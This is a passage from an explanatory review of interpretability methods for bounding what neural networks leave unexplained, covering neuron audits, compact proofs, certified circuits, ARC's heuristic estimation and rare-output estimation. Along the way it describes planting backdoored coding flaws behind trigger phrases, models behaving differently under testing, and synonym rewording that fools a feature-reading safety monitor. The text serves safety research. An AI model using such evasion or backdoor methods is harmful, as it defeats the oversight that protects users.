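Even if we know what every neuron responds to, we still have to work out what the neurons do together. A neuron also affects later layers in ways that a description of its inputs may not reveal. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the model towards the word "John", both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

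Overall, the results support Cammarata. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. But making a model get a single fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so explaining even one fact may involve many of them.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many. The study covered 23 open models and asked how many MLP neurons each must keep on every token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%, the figure from the Goodfire experiment that removed 92% of activations. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. However, the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. If 3% of those were neurons that nobody understands, each token would involve more than 8,000 of them. (The 3% is borrowed from Cammarata's figures for a different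 model, so this is only an illustration.)

inneratom-ai also found that the Goodfire experiment had left one always-active group of neurons untouched. Counting that group, the experiment kept about 18% of the active neurons, rather than 8%. The 90% figure itself is still waiting for an outside test, which inneratom-ai plans to publish.

Even if MLP neurons do not mix unrelated features, other parts of the network might. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that the neurons probably do not, but expects such mixing in the residual stream, the shared vector that every layer reads from and adds to. An audit of neurons alone would not show what happens in the residual stream.

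*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports mixed reactions from other researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch. Nanda found it interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because a neuron's label is only a small part of what there is to know about how a model works. Cammarata agrees that some people have taken the claims too far, and that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

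### Noise, special cases and organised mechanisms

Two remainders of the same size can pose very different risks. Diffuse noise, meaning many tiny influences that mostly cancel out, is unlikely to produce anything as specific as a hidden security flaw, though it can still make proofs about a network much harder. Researchers can test whether a remainder is noise by replacing its value on one input with its value on an unrelated input. If this hardly ever changes the output, even on unusual inputs, the remainder is plausibly noise.

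The evidence so far suggests that the unexplained part is not just noise. Engels and colleagues could predict much of the autoencoder error from the activation, and the error nodes in the bomb example had a specific effect. Introduced error may account for some of the rest. It is not part of the original network, so it cannot contain a hazard, but it can make a real missing mechanism harder to notice.

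If the unexplained remainder consists of many small special cases, it should shrink as the tools improve, with each larger autoencoder finding more features that make sense. The linearly predictable part of the error does roughly this. But autoencoders tend to learn common features before rare ones, so reducing the average error provides little evidence about a flaw with a rare trigger until the tools can find features as rare as that trigger.

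The most worrying possibility is that several unexplained parts form an organised mechanism that produces the same behaviour on related inputs. Researchers can test for this by rewording a prompt and checking whether the same part of the remainder still has the same effect. Chen and Lindsey's model refused several versions of the spaced-out question, which suggests a consistent mechanism, although they did not establish that the same error nodes were responsible each time. The attention heads that Zhang and colleagues added to the name circuit are a clearer example, because they accounted for a whole group of errors that the original explanation had missed.

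FVU and average loss cannot distinguish these possibilities because both are averages. To tell them apart, researchers need to know which inputs have large remainders and how changing those remainders affects the output.

### Evidence about one hazard

For the coding assistant, a team could start by measuring the remainder on the requests that matter, such as those that ask for login code or contain strange or obfuscated text. A low average remainder on ordinary text would not be a good substitute, given how badly the transcoder did on the scrambled malware request.

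The team could then plant the hazard by training a copy of the assistant to insert a hidden flaw after a certain phrase. Suppose the copy does so in 80 of 100 requests that contain the phrase. The team reruns those requests with the autoencoder error removed, so that only the known features remain. If the copy still inserts about 80 flaws, the known features are enough to produce the hazard. If it inserts only five but still writes working code, the remainder probably contains something the hazard needs. The team has to check that the code works because removing the error makes a model worse at everything, which could by itself explain the drop in flaws.

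The first result would not rule out a second route through the remainder. The team could test for one by taking the errors from requests that contain the phrase and inserting them into harmless requests, leaving the known features unchanged. If 300 independent attempts produced no flaw, the team could be 95% confident, by the 3/n rule, that such transplants cause the flaw no more than about 1% of the time. Together, the two experiments would be good evidence that this planted hazard works through known features. As with any model organism, the evidence would be weaker for a hazard that arose by itself, though planting the flaw in several ways, with different triggers, would help.

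If researchers suspect that a particular round of training introduced the hazard, they can also compare the model before and after it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared models neuron by neuron and used the differences to find behaviours that training had planted, including backdoors. This narrows the search to what changed, so researchers do not have to explain everything the two versions share.

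The same study shows why a change in a model's behaviour is not enough to establish that it has lost knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. The models did worse on tests of that knowledge, but most of the methods appeared to have hidden it rather than removed it.

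## Bounding the unexplained part by proof

The unexplained part of a network could behave worse on an untested input than on any input researchers have measured. A proof can rule this out for every input in a stated set, and researchers do not need to understand the unexplained part first. They assume that it does as much damage as possible, then check whether the network still behaves correctly.

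### How an explanation becomes a guarantee

Gross and colleagues developed this method, which they call *compact proofs*, for their networks that return the largest of four numbers. Each proof consists of a computer program that reads a network's weights and returns a percentage, and a written argument that the network's true accuracy is at least that percentage, whatever the weights are.

Researchers use the explanation to decide which calculations the program can skip. If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee gets weaker but stays true. For example, a program based on the mistaken idea that the attention head attends to the smallest number would account for almost none of the network's correct answers, so it would return a percentage near zero.

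Because the written argument applies to any weights, Gross and colleagues could run the same programs on all 151 networks. This would also suit a developer who updates a model often, since they would only have to rerun the program.

The researchers devised 102 proof strategies and compared them on length and tightness. Length is roughly the amount of arithmetic the proof's program performs, and tightness is the guaranteed accuracy divided by the true accuracy.

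The longest proof runs the network on all 16,777,216 lists without using the explanation. This takes about a minute, according to AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), a podcast interview. But each extra number in the list multiplies the work by at least 64, so at that speed lists of ten numbers would take more than 130,000 years.

A shorter proof checks only lists with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number and one other. To cover the list 12, 40, 7, 33, it checks simpler lists such as 12, 40, 12, 33 and 7, 40, 7, 33. If the network is right on all the simpler versions, it must also be right on the original. Roughly, the reason is that the head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position, so a mixture of 12 and 7 cannot do more harm than the worse of the two. The explanation also implies that the order of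 the numbers hardly matters, so the program can assume the worst order without weakening the bound much. Gross and colleagues call this proof cubic because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible values.

Sub-cubic proofs use more of the explanation. The head gives little weight to numbers far below the largest, so the program groups them and assumes the head copies whichever would do the most harm.

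| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, worst cases taken separately | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, direct path simplified, error bounded carefully | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| Sub-cubic, direct path simplified, error bounded crudely | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times less arithmetic than checking every list, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. That gap still matters for safety, because on average the proof cannot rule out an error on nearly 800,000 lists, although the networks get only about 13,000 wrong. For the other 95% of lists, however, it proves that the network makes no mistakes, and it identifies those lists.

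### Charging for the remainder

Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a *pessimal ablation*, which replaces the unexplained part with whatever values hurt performance most. Sampling can only estimate ε in the β + ε bound, but a pessimal ablation gives a limit that holds for every input in the set.

Because of this, simplifying a seemingly unimportant part of the network can greatly weaken the guarantee. The "direct path" in the table is the route by which the last number influences the answer without passing through the attention head, and it contributes almost nothing to the networks' accuracy. But when a proof simplified this path and used a crude limit on the resulting error, the guarantee fell to almost zero. A more careful limit, which took about the same amount of computation, brought it back to 63.3%.

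The row in which the proof takes worst cases separately shows another way to lose tightness. Suppose one component adds 5 to the right answer's score when the largest number is even and subtracts 5 when it is odd, and another component does the opposite. Together they always add zero. A program that finds the worst case of each component separately gets −10, because it combines the odd case for one with the even case for the other. Gross and colleagues reduced this kind of error by moving the second component's average effect in each case into the first component before looking for the worst case. This raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

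The less faithful an explanation is, the larger the worst-case allowance a proof must make for what it leaves out, and the looser the guarantee. In these networks, a single pattern (larger numbers get more attention) accounts for most of the variation in the attention scores, and is on average about 620 times as strong as the next pattern. Some proof strategies keep only this main pattern and make a worst-case allowance for the rest. Proofs of the same kind gave tighter guarantees for networks where the main pattern was more dominant. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the pattern's dominance explained 41% of the variation in tightness between networks. This is suggestive evidence from one very simple type of network, but the trend is what the method should produce.

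### Structureless noise

A key obstacle to short proofs is what Gross and colleagues call *structureless noise*, many small errors with no known pattern. Suppose an explanation predicts that the right answer leads its nearest rival by 5, but it omits 100 components, each of which can raise or lower that lead by at most 0.1.

- If all 100 errors push the same way, they change the lead by 100 × 0.1 = 10. This is more than 5, so the proof fails.
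- If the errors are independent and average zero, their sum is typically no more than about √100 × 0.1 = 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of random numbers, they would wipe out the lead on fewer than four inputs in a million.

The proof cannot use the second calculation unless someone shows that the errors are independent. A network whose 100 errors are all in the same direction after one unusual phrase could look just as good on average as one whose errors are independent. Assuming the worst case makes a proof informative about rare hazards, but it is also why proofs so often guarantee nothing.

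Errors can also grow as they pass through a network's layers. Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, states a limit for a network whose layers researchers have replaced with approximations. If the approximation of layer i is never off by more than εᵢ, and layer j can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a factor of Lⱼ, then

total error ≤ Σᵢ εᵢ × (product of Lⱼ over all later layers j)

If each of 12 layers adds an error of 0.01 and no layer amplifies the error from earlier layers, the total error is at most 0.12. If every layer can double the error it receives, the limit rises to about 41, though the true error may be tiny in both cases.

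Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices that determine the attention scores in a single attention head. The resulting error in the scores was small, but their worst-case bound on it was orders of magnitude larger, so the proof guaranteed nothing. They suspected that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why such errors don't accumulate.

One remedy is to retrain a network to suppress noise that serves no purpose. In the AXRP interview, Gross describes a harder kind of noise from circuits that are irrelevant to the current input but useful on others. Researchers cannot simply remove this noise. They might have to rearrange the network so that its circuits avoid interfering with one another systematically rather than by luck. The Alignment Research Center's alternative is to give up proof and estimate the typical error.

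### Three explanations of the same networks

Proofs can also compare explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied small networks that are given two reorderings of five objects and must name the single reordering that has the same effect as performing the first and then the second. There are 120 reorderings, so there are 14,400 possible pairs.

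Other researchers had already published two explanations, one in 2023 and one in 2024. According to the first, the network represents each reordering as a matrix and multiplies the matrices, but it didn't explain how the network does the multiplication. The second described how individual neurons respond in nearly the same way to whole families of reorderings, such as all those that move the second object to fourth place. Many different sets of weights fit that description, and some would make a network that performs badly.

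Wu and colleagues found further structure that explained both sets of observations. In an idealised version of the network, the scores have a symmetry that makes all 14,400 pairs equivalent, so checking one pair is enough to establish the accuracy on all of them. The real network only approximates this ideal. The proof therefore checks, for each pair, whether the right answer's smallest possible lead in the idealised network is larger than the most the real network could reduce it. If it is, the real network must be right on that pair. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of pairs that pass this check.

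The researchers trained 100 networks, all of which were 100% accurate. A proof based on the 2024 explanation guaranteed 0% accuracy for each. A proof based on the new explanation guaranteed 50.4% on average and took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. Its guarantees were near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the rest.

Wu and colleagues examined the networks with poor guarantees and found that many differed from the explanation in one of two ways. Among the 55 networks with neither difference, the average guarantee was 91.7%. By looking at where the proofs failed, the researchers had found networks that gave perfect answers but that they did not yet understand.

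Intervention experiments were less informative. Supporters of the 2024 explanation had tested it by changing the networks' internals and observing the effects. Wu and colleagues repeated those tests on a network for which the explanation could not be true, and the results still favored it.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity. A tight guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee of 0% may only mean that the researchers made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions when they turned the explanation into a program. Wu and colleagues accept that this may have happened with the 2024 explanation, whose observations about individual neurons were correct.

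### Circuits with provable guarantees

Gross and Wu both started with an explanation and then looked for a proof, whereas Hadad and colleagues built the proof into the search for a circuit. Their algorithm starts with a whole image-recognition network and tries to remove one component at a time. It removes a component only if a verification program proves that the remaining circuit's output would stay within a set amount of the full network's for every image within a small distance of any in a chosen set of images.

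Circuits from the usual method, which checks only sample images, met this standard in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. The new circuits met it every time and were only slightly larger, averaging 19 components instead of 16 on one dataset of small photographs. But finding one took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second.

Hadad and colleagues also certified circuits against changes in the parts of the model outside the circuit. Their test covers every combination of values those parts can take when the input varies within a given region. Between a third and two-thirds of the circuits found with ordinary zero or average ablation passed.

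These networks are far smaller than language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied a related method to two attention heads in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had assigned both heads the same role in their name circuit, detecting when a name appears twice. Zhang and Huang's team tried to prove that each head would keep attending most to the same word if the numbers representing the prompt changed slightly. They succeeded on all 60 test prompts for one head, but on only one of the 60 for the other.

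The permitted changes were so small that even changes two to four times as large would cover only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different word. The guarantee therefore does not extend to any other real prompt. The results do show that two heads with the same label can differ greatly in how reliably they perform the labelled function. For deeper layers, the method relies partly on error estimates from samples.

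### Guarantees for replacement models

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved limits on the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders and transcoders, mostly for GPT-2. They worried that someone could mislead a safety monitor by rewording a request. In their example, a request about growing a culture of a pathogen activates features for pathogens. After someone swaps a few words for synonyms, the most active features describe workplace culture, and a monitor that reads those features would let the request through.

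For each layer, they defined a region of activations around the ones that a sentence and its reworded versions produce. A verification program then computed an upper limit on the autoencoder's error within that region. These limits were substantial in every layer and tended to be larger in later ones. Deliberate attacks also found larger errors in later layers, so the trend was not just a result of the program overestimating the error.

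Retraining one autoencoder to make its errors easier to bound reduced the proven limit on them by about 90%. It also reduced the number of active features, which should make the autoencoder easier to read. Yet only two or three of the 20 features most active on the original sentence could be proven to stay among the top 20 throughout the region. The researchers attribute this mainly to GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases when they replaced a single word with a synonym.

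A proof for the whole model would have to show that everything leaving one layer's region falls inside the next layer's region. Ladner and Althoff have not shown this. The region for the retrained autoencoder's layer was about five times too small. They also point out that a replacement can be faithful and still incomplete, because an autoencoder with too few features may have none for an unsafe concept. A small proven error limits how much information is missing, but that information could still be dangerous.

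### Changing the model to make a proof possible

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) begins with circuits that choose the right closing quotation mark or bracket in a model the size of GPT-2. Circuits with relatively few connections were almost exact, giving the right answer on 247 of 256 new prompts, then 255 of 256, then 511 of 512. One bracket circuit was right every time, but it included all 144 of the model's attention heads.

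Somani therefore changed the model. The changes included removing its normalisation layers, whose divisions and square roots are hard to reason about, and replacing attention heads with short programs that select words by identity and position. After limited retraining, a three-step circuit for quotation marks passed every check on a list of 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. The model's general performance fell only slightly.

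The circuit's answers on the 1,280 prompts can be checked by running it. The proof also shows that those answers would stay the same under any small change to the circuit's final activations, and that every connection in the circuit is necessary for some prompts. Somani does not claim that the original model used this circuit, or that the circuit works on other prompts. The solver found a short input outside the 1,280 on which it fails.

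The original model still produced the right quotation mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts after the two attention heads that the search had selected were disabled. The model had another route to the same answer, and a proof about one circuit does not rule out a second. To show that a hazard is absent, the proof has to cover the whole network or include a worst-case bound on everything outside the circuit.

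### What automated proof writing changes

"Compact" describes how little work a proof takes to check, regardless of how hard it was to find. Gross and colleagues had to devise their proof strategies themselves, which took knowledge of both the network and the mathematics, and they do not count that work as part of a proof's length.

AI is making this work easier. Ladner and Althoff used AI tools to run their experiments and to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Manifund's *formally verified autoresearch for theoretical mech interp*, a funding proposal, describes a pilot from August to November 2026 in which an AI agent works on the theory of interpretability and must have every proof checked in Lean. Such an agent can produce plausible but wrong proofs, so it is much more useful if a computer can reject them.

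Gross thinks proofs are a good target for automated interpretability for the same reason. People have to decide whether to believe an AI system's description of what a neuron does, but if the system produces a valid proof about the network, they can grade its understanding by how short the proof is and how tight the guarantee is. A safety team could rely on such a proof even if nobody on the team found it illuminating.

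But a better proof writer does not remove structureless noise, and it cannot find a short proof with a tight guarantee if none exists. It also does not reduce the arithmetic needed to apply a given proof to a particular network, though other methods may. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) merges similar neurons to make a smaller network that outputs a range of values, and proves that the original network's output always falls inside that range. Some facts that a verifier establishes about the smaller network then hold for the original too. The paper uses this method to prove which parts of an input are enough to determine a network's answer, but does not apply it to circuits.

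A computer-checked theorem can also depend on unproved assumptions. Andric's formula for total error has a complete proof in Lean, but the formula requires a limit on each layer's error that holds for every possible input. To apply it to a 1.1-billion-parameter language model, Andric used the largest errors measured on a set of test prompts. The result is useful evidence about those prompts but not a guarantee about others. Reviewers of a safety case would need to check where the numbers put into a theorem came from, as well as whether the theorem is true.

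### What a guarantee covers

Gross and colleagues note that the method works for any formally defined measure of performance, not only accuracy. It can also handle different input distributions, because the program splits the inputs into cases and finds the worst result in each. To prove that a network never fails, the program would have to succeed in every case. Gross says in the interview that such a proof needs no change of strategy, though the resulting bounds might be much worse.

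The first difficulty for the coding assistant is that nobody has a formal definition of "hidden security flaw" that covers every way of writing insecure code. A team could define something narrower, such as code that turns off the check on a website's security certificate, and try to prove that the assistant never writes it when asked for a login page. A successful proof would not rule out other flaws.

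The team would also have to define the set of requests. A limit that covers small changes to known prompts does not cover an entirely new prompt. The property concerns a whole program, which the assistant writes one token at a time, each token becoming part of the input for the next. The language-model proofs described here concern a single next token or the activations inside the network. A proof about the assistant's code would have to hold through hundreds or thousands of such steps, for every partial program the assistant might have written.

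## Bounding the unexplained part by estimation and anomaly detection

A proof has to assume the worst about the unexplained part of a network, and in large networks this tends to make the bound so loose that the proof guarantees nothing. Researchers can instead estimate what the unexplained part will probably do, or monitor for inputs on which it largely determines the output. Neither approach gives a guarantee, but either might work on networks too large for proofs.

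### Heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers provable guarantees for large neural networks unworkable as a long-term goal. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, it proposes heuristic explanations instead. A *heuristic explanation* is a best guess about a network's behaviour, based on the structure researchers have found and the assumption that the rest has no structure that matters. If someone later points out more structure, the guess has to change.

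Mathematicians often reason this way. They can guess without a proof that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, because they know of no reason for one digit to be more common than another.

In the last section's example, 100 small errors could reduce the right answer's lead by 10 if they all acted in the same direction, but by only about 1 if they were independent. A proof has to use the worst case of 10, while a heuristic explanation uses the estimate of 1 until someone finds a reason for the errors to act in the same direction.

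Interpretability researchers already make such assumptions. When they find that one neuron detects curves and passes the result to another, they assume that no third neuron cancels the signal, unless they have seen one that does.

ARC tried the idea on the largest-number network that Gross and colleagues studied. ARC's heuristic explanation roughly follows the cubic proof from that study but approximates the errors instead of bounding them. ARC reports that its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did.

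For a safety claim, though, the default assumption that the unexplained part contains no organised mechanisms is a large one, because a hidden hazard might be such a mechanism. ARC hopes to make the conclusion robust by searching thoroughly for structure, so the estimate is only as trustworthy as that search.

### Surprise accounting

ARC measures the quality of a heuristic explanation in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. The total for an explanation is

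total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the facts given the explanation

The first term counts the details that had to be a certain way for the explanation to work. The second measures how unlikely the facts still look once we accept the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each true or false. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

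| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits left in the facts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is as uncertain as a coin flip, so the 256 outputs have a total surprise of 256 bits. An OR gate gives TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so noticing that the last gate is an OR cuts the surprise of each output to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. Describing the pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits to the explanation and removes almost exactly as many from the surprise of the outputs. But it prepares for the last step, which shows that one half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the other half. The OR of the two halves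 is therefore always TRUE, which leaves no surprise in the outputs.

One way to measure what an explanation leaves unexplained is to count the bits still needed to specify the facts once the explanation is given. Explaining a rare hazard barely improves this measure. Suppose a network behaves safely on all but one of a million inputs. An explanation that treats the exception as a one-in-a-million accident leaves about 21 bits unexplained. Specifying which input is the exception takes about 20 bits. The two explanations therefore score almost the same, although only the second identifies the danger. A hazard with a simple trigger that covers many inputs would take fewer bits to describe, so it would be more worthwhile to include.

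Someone must also know the facts before counting the surprise in them, so a harmful output that nobody has observed adds nothing to the total.

ARC eventually wants to find explanations automatically, using gradient descent (the method used to train networks) to adjust their details and minimize the total surprise. It expects to have to do this while the network is training, partly to account for any backdoors introduced during training.

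### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on n random inputs and take the mean, which has an expected squared error of

variance of the output / n

ARC's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the list of the network's weights, that would let a "mechanistic" method estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling does in the same computing time. If the output is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, this average is the probability of catastrophe.

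An explanation could trivially meet this standard by including the answer, so ARC requires one fixed explanation to support accurate estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. Suppose a rough analysis of a network gives an estimated average output of 0, and the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 test inputs. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic method would correct its estimate for those 100 inputs only, unless an explanation showed why the network should also output 1 on the others. This seems perverse for most networks, but it makes more sense for one that might recognise tests and behave differently in them.

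ARC's explanations are meant for algorithms to use, so they may be as large as the network and just as hard to read. ARC wants a full explanation even if nobody can understand it, whereas most interpretability research seeks a partial one that a person can understand.

ARC illustrates how much structure can help with a hypothetical catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of the catastrophe is therefore 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, whereas estimating the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸. But if one trigger phrase caused all three conditions, they would not be independent, and the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

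### Why rare events make success hard to judge

Suppose we want to know how often a four-digit combination lock opens when someone tries random combinations. Only one of the 10,000 combinations works, so the true probability is 0.0001.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of a lock's possible combinations opens it, and we want to estimate that fraction. Guessing zero without trying any combinations gives a squared error of 0.0001², or 10⁻⁸. Trying 100 random combinations usually gives an estimate of zero too, but about 1% of the time one combination works and the estimate is 100 times too high. The expected squared error from sampling is therefore about 0.0001/100, or 10⁻⁶, which is 100 times that of the uninformed guess. Sampling needs about 10,000 tries to match the guess's error.

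Now suppose an X-ray shows that the first digit must be 8. The tester then only needs to try combinations that start with 8 and divide the resulting rate by ten. This very partial explanation makes the expected squared error ten times smaller for the same number of tries, and about 1,000 tries are enough to do as well as guessing zero.

The example also shows that matching the accuracy of sampling can be a weak achievement. When an event is very rare, a method that always estimates its probability as zero has lower squared error than sampling, but is useless for safety. Relative error is a fairer test because an estimate of zero always has a relative error of 100%.

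Any such test also requires knowing the true probability. Four billion samples would contain only about four examples of an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹, and nobody could use sampling to check an estimate for an event with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸.

### Results on random networks

ARC began with networks whose weights are random. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied MLPs on their own, with inputs drawn at random from a bell curve. Their algorithm starts with the known distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of the activations layer by layer, without running any input through the network. It describes each distribution with *cumulants*, statistics such as the mean, the variance and measures of how far the shape departs from a bell curve.

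For random networks with a fixed number of layers, the best version provably needs less computation than sampling to reach the same squared error, if that error is small enough. The factor saved grows in proportion to the network's width. In experiments at width 256, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling.

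The researchers also tested rare events by setting the network to output 1 only when a final value exceeded a threshold. As in the lock example, with enough compute for about 5,700 samples, sampling was worse than guessing zero for any probability below 1 in 5,700. The cumulant method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities around two in a million, and it beat all the alternatives until the probabilities were almost 100 times smaller than that.

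These results come from random networks, which have no learned behaviour and therefore no learned hazards. The methods also work less well on deeper networks. ARC and the company AIcrowd ran a contest with $100,000 in prizes to find better methods, open to any approach, including sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), by one of the contestants, surveys the published entries from the first phase, which used random networks with 32 layers. Propagating only means and variances gave about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. The improvement from ARC's own third-order method shrank from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32, where the method was also unstable.

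The leading published entries all ran inputs through the network, but they selected the inputs more carefully than random sampling does, or used the weights to decide where sampling was needed. The survey omits many contestants with good scores because they did not publish their methods. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an entry from the second phase, which used 16-layer networks. The entry averaged estimates from propagation and sampling, weighted 75% and 25%, and improved on its baseline by about 25%. For now, knowing a deep network's weights seems more useful for guiding sampling than for replacing it.

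Trained networks are harder to estimate, and ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that good estimates for them are difficult to design "even for tiny models". ARC plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it appears. One reason is that the structure may be impossible to recover afterwards. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its behaviour, and the same would be true of a network whose weights were scrambled like that. But *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC researcher, says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into a better estimate.

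In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which the director thinks is very likely. The second is that finding an explanation for a trained network is not much harder than training it, which the director thinks is less likely than not. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

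### Estimating rare outputs of language models

Other methods for estimating rare events work on small trained language models, although they rely on samples. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested four of them on transformers with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated how often a model's top prediction would be a particular token on random inputs of a given kind, such as strings of Spanish words or Python code. The chosen tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, too few to make any of these tokens likely to appear under ordinary sampling. To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model about four billion times on each kind of input.

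Two of the methods use *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare event more common. To correct for this, each success counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, where p(x) is the input's original probability and q(x) is its new one. Suppose a phrase that makes our coding assistant insert a hidden flaw appears in one request in a billion. Testers could include it in half of their requests and count each resulting flaw as two billionths. But first they would have to find the phrase. Wu and Hilton's methods search for useful inputs by following gradients, which show how changing each token would affect the target's score.

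The other two methods use *activation extrapolation*. They fit a distribution to the activations or output scores from ordinary inputs and estimate how often that distribution would produce the rare output. The better method splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns about 65,000 real activations into more than four billion artificial ones. This works well only if the parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

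Importance sampling methods were more accurate than extrapolation methods. The better extrapolation method also beat ordinary sampling, but the simpler one, which fits a bell curve to differences between output scores, barely did.

Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because it works without finding an input that causes the event. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose outputs look random. Finding an input that produces a particular output is practically impossible, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating all outputs as equally likely.

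Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and data and found that importance sampling often estimated a probability of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, because the search found no input that produced them. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in real use. The better extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

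Their own method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It starts with a population of activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the target token, makes variations of them, and repeats. If it keeps a tenth in each of nine rounds, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁹. The estimates were less biased than those from extrapolation, but their errors varied more from token to token. Some estimates were far too low because the distribution the method assumed did not match the extremes of the real one.

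Which method came out best depended on the cost of each kind of error. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, Wu and Hilton's score is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The score penalises underestimates more than overestimates. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores 1.4 (lower is better). The extrapolation method beat Parulekar and Liu's method on this score because it tended to overestimate. When they penalised both errors about equally, their method did better on two of the three models and about equally well on the third. A safety team would usually prefer an overestimate, but the extrapolation method's tendency to overestimate on these tokens does not guarantee that it will do so for a new hazard.

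All these experiments concern a single token, and their random inputs are unlike real requests. Wu and Hilton suggest defining a more realistic event by asking a second model whether code contains bugs. The estimate for the coding assistant would then depend on how well the second model recognises hidden flaws.

### Forecasting from smaller tests

A developer may also want to know how much worse the worst answer will get as more people use a system. Jones and colleagues (2025) developed a method for estimating this. As Parulekar and Liu explain, the method starts from *elicitation probabilities*, each the chance that a given request produces the harmful behaviour when the model answers it repeatedly. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, to extrapolate from a small set of test requests to the much larger number in deployment.

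As a simplified example of such a forecast, suppose a developer tests 10,000 requests. About 1,000 have an elicitation probability above one in a billion, 100 are above one in 100 million, and ten are above one in ten million. Each tenfold rise in probability cuts the number of requests by a factor of ten. If this pattern continues, ten million requests should include about one with an elicitation probability above one in a thousand, which is far higher than any in the test.

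The developer can measure such tiny probabilities for a specific piece of text, because a language model assigns a probability to every token it might write. Measuring them for a behaviour that can take many forms, such as a hidden flaw, is much harder.

The forecast assumes that people in deployment will send the same kinds of requests as in the test, and that the pattern continues beyond the most dangerous request tested. It does not require an explanation of the model, but one could give a reason to trust or doubt the second assumption, for example by showing whether the most dangerous requests all work through the same mechanism.

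### Mechanistic anomaly detection

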